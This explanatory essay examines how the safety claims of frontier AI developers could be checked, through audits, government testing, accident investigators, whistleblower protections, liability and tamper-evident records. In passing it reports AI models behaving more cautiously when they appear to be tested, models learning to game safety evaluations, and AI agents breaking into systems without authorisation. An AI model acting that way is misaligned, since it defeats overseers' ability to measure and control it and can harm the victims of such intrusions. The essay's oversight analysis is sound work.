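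Other proposed sources of money include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and customers in high-risk fields. None is recommended over the others, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. Insurers would want an accurate estimate of the losses they cover, but they would care less about a catastrophe far larger than their policies. A levy would be cheap. If each of the six companies paid $5 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million a year, and a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.025% of that revenue. AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company, so an auditor paid by a developer could not provide high assurance, however good its access was.

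Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, while AI has only a few developers and few auditors qualified to examine them. A regulator or other independent body could still pick the auditor. A second team could also repeat some of the auditor's work, at least for test scores and logs. It could rerun a random fifth of the tests and publish any differences.

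### AI audits so far

For several years, developers have let outsiders test some models, but few of these tests amount to audits. METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits, have tested models for dangerous abilities and deception, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. British and American government institutes have tested models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues found that most testers could only send requests to a model and read its answers, though some government testers saw internal documents and the model's reasoning. As of December 2025, the researchers knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

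METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models has been counted among the first audits at AAL-1. METR saw an unredacted version and could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. In 2026, an outside review found gaps in a developer's internal monitoring, and the developer then acted on them.

Charitable donors and the developers themselves have funded outside testers. Each tester negotiates its own contract, usually a confidential one, so rights to publish vary. Some system cards don't name the outside testers. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements, but a reader of most system cards can't tell whether a tester was free to disagree in public.

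In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators who have a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

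Andersen's auditors worked in Enron's building for years, which supports Chiodo's worry. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than documents, and it is hard to get that access without risking their independence. Rotating audit staff regularly, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for lead partners, would help. So would an outside body that could read the full report and judge whether the redactions were fair.

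### Is there anything definite to audit?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, raises the more basic worry that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a statement about cash because everyone agrees what cash is and how to count it. But companies' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Even a good score on a test of a model's behaviour may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

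An auditor might see better behaviour from a model than a customer would, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in EPA tests than on the road. Research by the nonprofit Transluce gives some support to this concern. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

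Cotra would rather have outsiders carry out scientific investigations. They would choose important questions, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers could judge it for themselves instead of trusting the investigator's verdict. Rival companies could copy methods that worked, scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate, and everyone could see which investigators were too friendly to the companies. METR tried to do this in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. It described its methods but didn't publish its code or the instructions it gave to models.

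Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They say that there are still no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that companies seldom make claims specific enough to verify. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's, which is close to what Cotra means by an investigation.

But some important claims are already specific. A competent auditor could check whether a filter was on, a monitoring system covered a particular test, or a test environment had an internet connection, without any theory of how AI might escape human control. OpenAI and Anthropic got these kinds of facts wrong in 2026. Requiring audits might also push companies to make clearer claims. In the 1930s, American law began to require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, before the accounting profession had started to issue regular standards.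 Cotra could fairly answer that accountants at least agreed on the unit of measurement.

Publishing the evidence has limits too, because someone has to examine the most dangerous material in private and report a conclusion. Audits are worth having now for claims about what a company did, but Cotra is right that a formal audit of whether a model could escape control would mostly lend authority to guesswork. A newspaper might still report that the company had "passed its audit", and readers probably wouldn't ask which kind of claim the auditor had checked.

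### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because only a counterpart can check each developer's work. People with those skills can usually earn much more by building models, and many already own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

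Large accounting and security firms could supply some of the missing staff and hire AI specialists as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues think this would allow broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, though not at the highest. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but let experts who disclose such ties do narrower work.

A law that suddenly required many audits could lower their quality. Gujarat's courts ordered audits with strict rules, which led to a market where factories could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200. AI audits will never be that cheap, but companies that need a signature by a deadline may settle for a less demanding auditor.

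### Who wants to make audits compulsory?

Some states have begun by working out who may act as an AI auditor. According to Transparency Coalition, California passed two laws in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Of the three states, only Illinois has a new law that requires frontier developers to have an audit.

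The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit to independent audits. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI announced its support for the audit requirement on 15 September, the first time it had backed a federal mandate of this kind. Days earlier, it had asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included independent assessment and checks before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

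A developer has good commercial reasons to want compulsory audits. A rival that skips them saves money and time, so a careful company is better off if its rivals must be audited too. An audit can also help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. The cost is trivial for OpenAI but could deter a small start-up, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the largest developers. Federal audits might also mean losing state laws, as they would under the Great American AI Act. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected that bill within hours of its release.

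The state-assigned evaluators in California's AB 1 come closest to what worked in Gujarat. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes them as independent safety auditors. A developer could not drop an evaluator for a critical report, though evaluators would still face the temptations of working alongside the developer's staff.

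## What other checks could replace or support company reports?

Auditors can tell people what they found, but they can't stop a release, and they may never hear of an accident that the company doesn't disclose. Government testers, accident investigators, employees and shareholders could fill some of these gaps.

### Government testing and licensing

A government can check a test score by running the test itself. An official who ran Larch's virology questions on its model would see the refusals the same day. The official would still have to trust Larch to hand over the version that customers will get and to disclose any other models it had built. A model that recognises tests might also behave as misleadingly for an official as for its maker.

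The American government tests AI systems through a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That budget would cover 20 experts if each cost $500,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads. A new director started in April and left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

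Officially, developers deal with these testers by choice. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models (Alston Privacy's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*). He told three agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

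The government has already held up releases. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

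Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a better record of publishing what it finds, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share them before release, and it reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). One government could therefore interrupt another's safety testing just by asking developers to withhold their models.

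The main objection to relying on government testers is that politicians may control what they test and what they say. The White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally and planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, and both could happen. As long as the results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a president delayed a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed him. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of each test would help.

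Three bills in Congress would give this improvised veto a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The revised FRONTIER Act, which its original Republican sponsor hasn't formally joined, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Most of that act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

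Licensing also gives developers a stronger reason to report, because they can't get permission to sell if they withhold evidence. Volkswagen finally admitted cheating on emissions tests when US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new diesel cars.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

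In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The industry would fund the body, but independent members would hold a majority on its board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead favours a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), while OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States.

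September's plan involved less government than Hassabis had wanted. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report that the three companies hope to launch their own authority by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report, the authority would write rules for incident reports, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

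A common standard that specified how to count refusals would prevent Larch from picking the method that gave the more convenient score. Stan reports that each of the six companies in the Joint Commitment has promised to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, but those standards could easily differ between companies.

But the authority would still rely on what its members sent it, and nobody has said what it could do to a member that cheated. A developer that it expelled could carry on, whereas a firm that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public, because the law requires nearly all brokers who do so to be members.

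Critics also expect capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. CFR compares the idea with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. 李 reports another worry, that the founders could write standards that keep out competitors, especially those that publish their models' weights. FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through a side of the business they didn't supervise. Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. Government supervision can also fail. The SEC received detailed warnings about Madoff and still missed the fraud.

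CFR proposes that only people with no industry money define what "safe" means, that companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest institutions run the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. These are sensible protections, but the September plan, as reported, includes none of them. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). If companies trusted each other enough to allow it, this would bring AI closer to the peer inspections at American nuclear plants.

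### Investigating accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because its investigators sometimes have to criticise the department's agencies. The manufacturer's engineers help gather the facts but don't take part in the analysis. Courts can't admit the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to keep quiet.

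An AI investigator with these powers could have asked why a warning in late May didn't reach the people at OpenAI who needed it, and could have demanded the emails in which employees had told executives about poor monitoring. METR and Redwood examined how the models behaved, and OpenAI decided what the two organisations could see.

The United States has already tried something similar in cybersecurity. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior officials' email. Microsoft published a blog post that September explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government had modelled partly on the NTSB, found that Microsoft didn't know how they had got it. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions. This is good evidence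 that an investigator can get a company's public account corrected even without the power to demand documents, which this board lacked. But the board was also easy to remove, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another large hack.

No American body has the role of investigating AI accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for aviation, though GovAI has asked for one. One objection is that an investigator cannot start until somebody reports an accident, so it would not learn of near misses that a developer hid. Another is that most of the people who understand a frontier model work for its developer. The NTSB has much the same problem with new aircraft, and handles it by getting facts from the manufacturer's experts but drawing its own conclusions.

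### Employees who speak up

The public learned of the warnings to OpenAI's executives only from a newspaper. An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a written report leaves something out.

California's SB 53 protects only some of these people. Its whistleblower chapter covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The chapter leaves out contractors, most ordinary engineers and anyone who goes to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

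An older California law protects any employee who tells the government about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It helps less when something is dangerous but legal. For example, an engineer who saw that nobody was monitoring a risky test, before any model had broken into anything, might have had no violation to report.

EU law covers many more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if officials have failed to act on an earlier report. If an employer punishes a whistleblower, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. But many employees of frontier developers work in California, where EU law is unlikely to protect their jobs.

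The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of the law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these protections.

Companies can reasonably object that employees may misunderstand what they see, hold grudges or leak dangerous details. These are reasons to send employees' reports to officials who can keep secrets, and to treat the reports as grounds for checking rather than as proof. The Japanese government neither kept the letter about TEPCO's reactors confidential nor treated it as grounds for checking.

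Financial rewards may be too small to persuade employees who own shares in the company to report it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties that result from their information. If California did the same, a whistleblower could receive at most $300,000 for a single violation, which is 30% of the maximum fine. An early employee of a frontier developer may own shares worth many times that.

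### Lawsuits, insurers and investors

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, whatever it said beforehand. A lawsuit also gives opponents access to the company's internal documents, because a court can order both sides to hand over relevant evidence. But a lawsuit needs someone who was harmed, knows it and can show who caused the harm. The SAFE AI Act would help a little by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

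Insurance could make some of this checking happen earlier. A cautious insurer asks about a company's safeguards before selling it a policy, and may refuse to pay if the answers were false. Larch's managers might take more care over an insurer's questionnaire than over a blog post. But so far, many insurers seem more inclined to avoid the risk than to inspect it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies.

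No AI developer or insurer could pay for a catastrophe. American nuclear law partly solves the same problem by making reactor owners share the cost, an arrangement AI companies don't have. Reactor owners buy the private insurance available, and if an accident costs more than that covers, every owner must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

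False statements to investors can cost a company much more than false statements to the public. A company that offers shares to the American public must give buyers a prospectus. If the prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out a fact needed to keep readers from being misled, people who bought those shares can recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may have to pay too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a reason to question the company's claims before the sale.

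When Anthropic first counted its models' break-ins, it missed one of the four. The count appeared in a blog post, so the honest mistake carried no obvious penalty. Suppose the prospectus for the company's planned share sale had repeated the error, investors had bought $20 billion of shares, and the price had fallen by 10% when the truth came out. If a court decided that the fourth break-in was important to investors, Anthropic could owe up to $2 billion, even though it hadn't lied. That is 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

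A prospectus may be franker than a system card, because a company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue if the harm occurs. Lawyers can weaken this effect by writing warnings so broad that they cover everything. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts, such as that safety is a company's top priority. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a prospectus has to cover a public danger, such as AI helping to create a virus, only to the extent that it matters to investors.

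### Records that nobody can quietly change

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix the contents of a file without showing it to anyone. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code. Let m be Larch's file of 120 answers, r a long random number that Larch keeps secret, and H the hash function. On the day of the test, Larch publishes

c = H(m, r)

With SHA-256, a common function, the code c is 64 characters long. The random number r stops outsiders from guessing possible files and checking whether the codes match. Months later, Larch gives an auditor the file m and the random number r, and the auditor recalculates the code. If anyone has changed even one answer, the new code will almost certainly be completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code.

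TEPCO's staff could not have quietly altered old inspection records if the company had published codes for them when they were new. Larch's answers were genuine, but its scoring was misleading. To prevent this, Larch would have had to commit to a scoring rule before the test, when it didn't yet know which rule would suit it better.

A commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed since Larch published the code. Larch could still invent the answers on the first day, or commit to ten files and later reveal only the best. A numbered public list of every test would make the other nine harder to hide. If Larch deleted a file, the code would show that it was missing but couldn't be used to restore it. Companies could adopt all of this now, since software developers have used hash functions to check files for decades.

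Hardware checks are less mature. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of which software they are running. Researchers have also proposed having chips regularly record a code for the model they are training. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training and see whether the codes match. These checks could show that a company trained a model as it described, or that customers are using the version officials tested.

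Records of computing use could also expose a training run that a company hadn't mentioned. Suppose Larch owns 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If its records account for only 60% of the chips' time over a year, the chips could have carried out about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the remaining time, enough for five training runs at California's threshold for a frontier model. Larch might have used that time to serve customers, but an inspector would know to ask about it.

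An inspector would still have to trust the chip's maker and know that Larch had declared all its chips. Developers worry that such checks could expose their secrets or create new ways for attackers to get into their systems. Inspectors could reduce the risk to secrets by working on the developer's premises. Nobody has yet shown that the full scheme works on the largest training runs.

Even perfect records wouldn't show that a model is safe. They can show what a company ran and what it measured, but safety depends on what the model will do in situations that nobody has tested. If a company committed to a badly designed test and followed its plan exactly, its records could prove what result it got, but that result would still be meaningless.

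### Which checks would work together?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She also wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The other checks can't change companies' behaviour alone either. People have to notice a problem, prove it, and have the power to make the company act.

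| What the company left out or got wrong | Who might notice | What could prove it | Who could make the company act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that lowered a danger score | A government tester | The stored answers, with an earlier commitment to them | A licensing authority |
| A break-in that the victim didn't detect | An employee or an auditor | Logs that the company couldn't alter unnoticed | The victim, through a lawsuit |
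| An unannounced internal model | An inspector who finds a gap in the computing records | An inspection on site | A regulator with power over internal use |
| Executives who ignored a warning | An employee | Emails that an investigator can demand | Shareholders, if the company misled them |

In late 2026, the people in the first column are easier to find than those in the last. Federal officials can block a release, but under rules the public can't see. The most useful additions would therefore depend on the place. California has some protection for whistleblowers but few officials who could test their claims, while Britain has capable testers without the power to demand access to a model.

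### Would the checks be worth the cost?

Many people think most of these checks would do more harm than good. In the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The largest harm is delay. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, a 30-day review postpones about $800 million in sales. Its users wait too, including hospitals that might have diagnosed patients better and companies that might have found flaws in their software before criminals did. If a foreign rival is three months behind, a month's delay gives up a third of the lead.

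The costs would also fall more heavily on smaller developers. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that regulation requires, and smaller developers have objected to Washington's private rulebook (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The benefits are uncertain, since the AI agent incidents of 2026 killed nobody and no one has shown that any of these checks would prevent a disaster. Government approval might even make people less careful.

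Much of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is, and nobody has the data to settle it. Suppose the checks cost $5 billion a year, mostly through delay, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The checks are then worth having if they cut the yearly chance of a disaster by at least half a percentage point. If that chance is 0.1%, even perfect checks aren't worth having, but if it is 5%, they are worth having if they would prevent one disaster in ten.

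The objection is much stronger against compulsory approval than against the less demanding checks. Publishing a code for a test file takes almost no effort, and protecting an engineer who reports a problem needn't delay a release. Even someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely could support both, if only to find out whether companies' reassuring reports are true.
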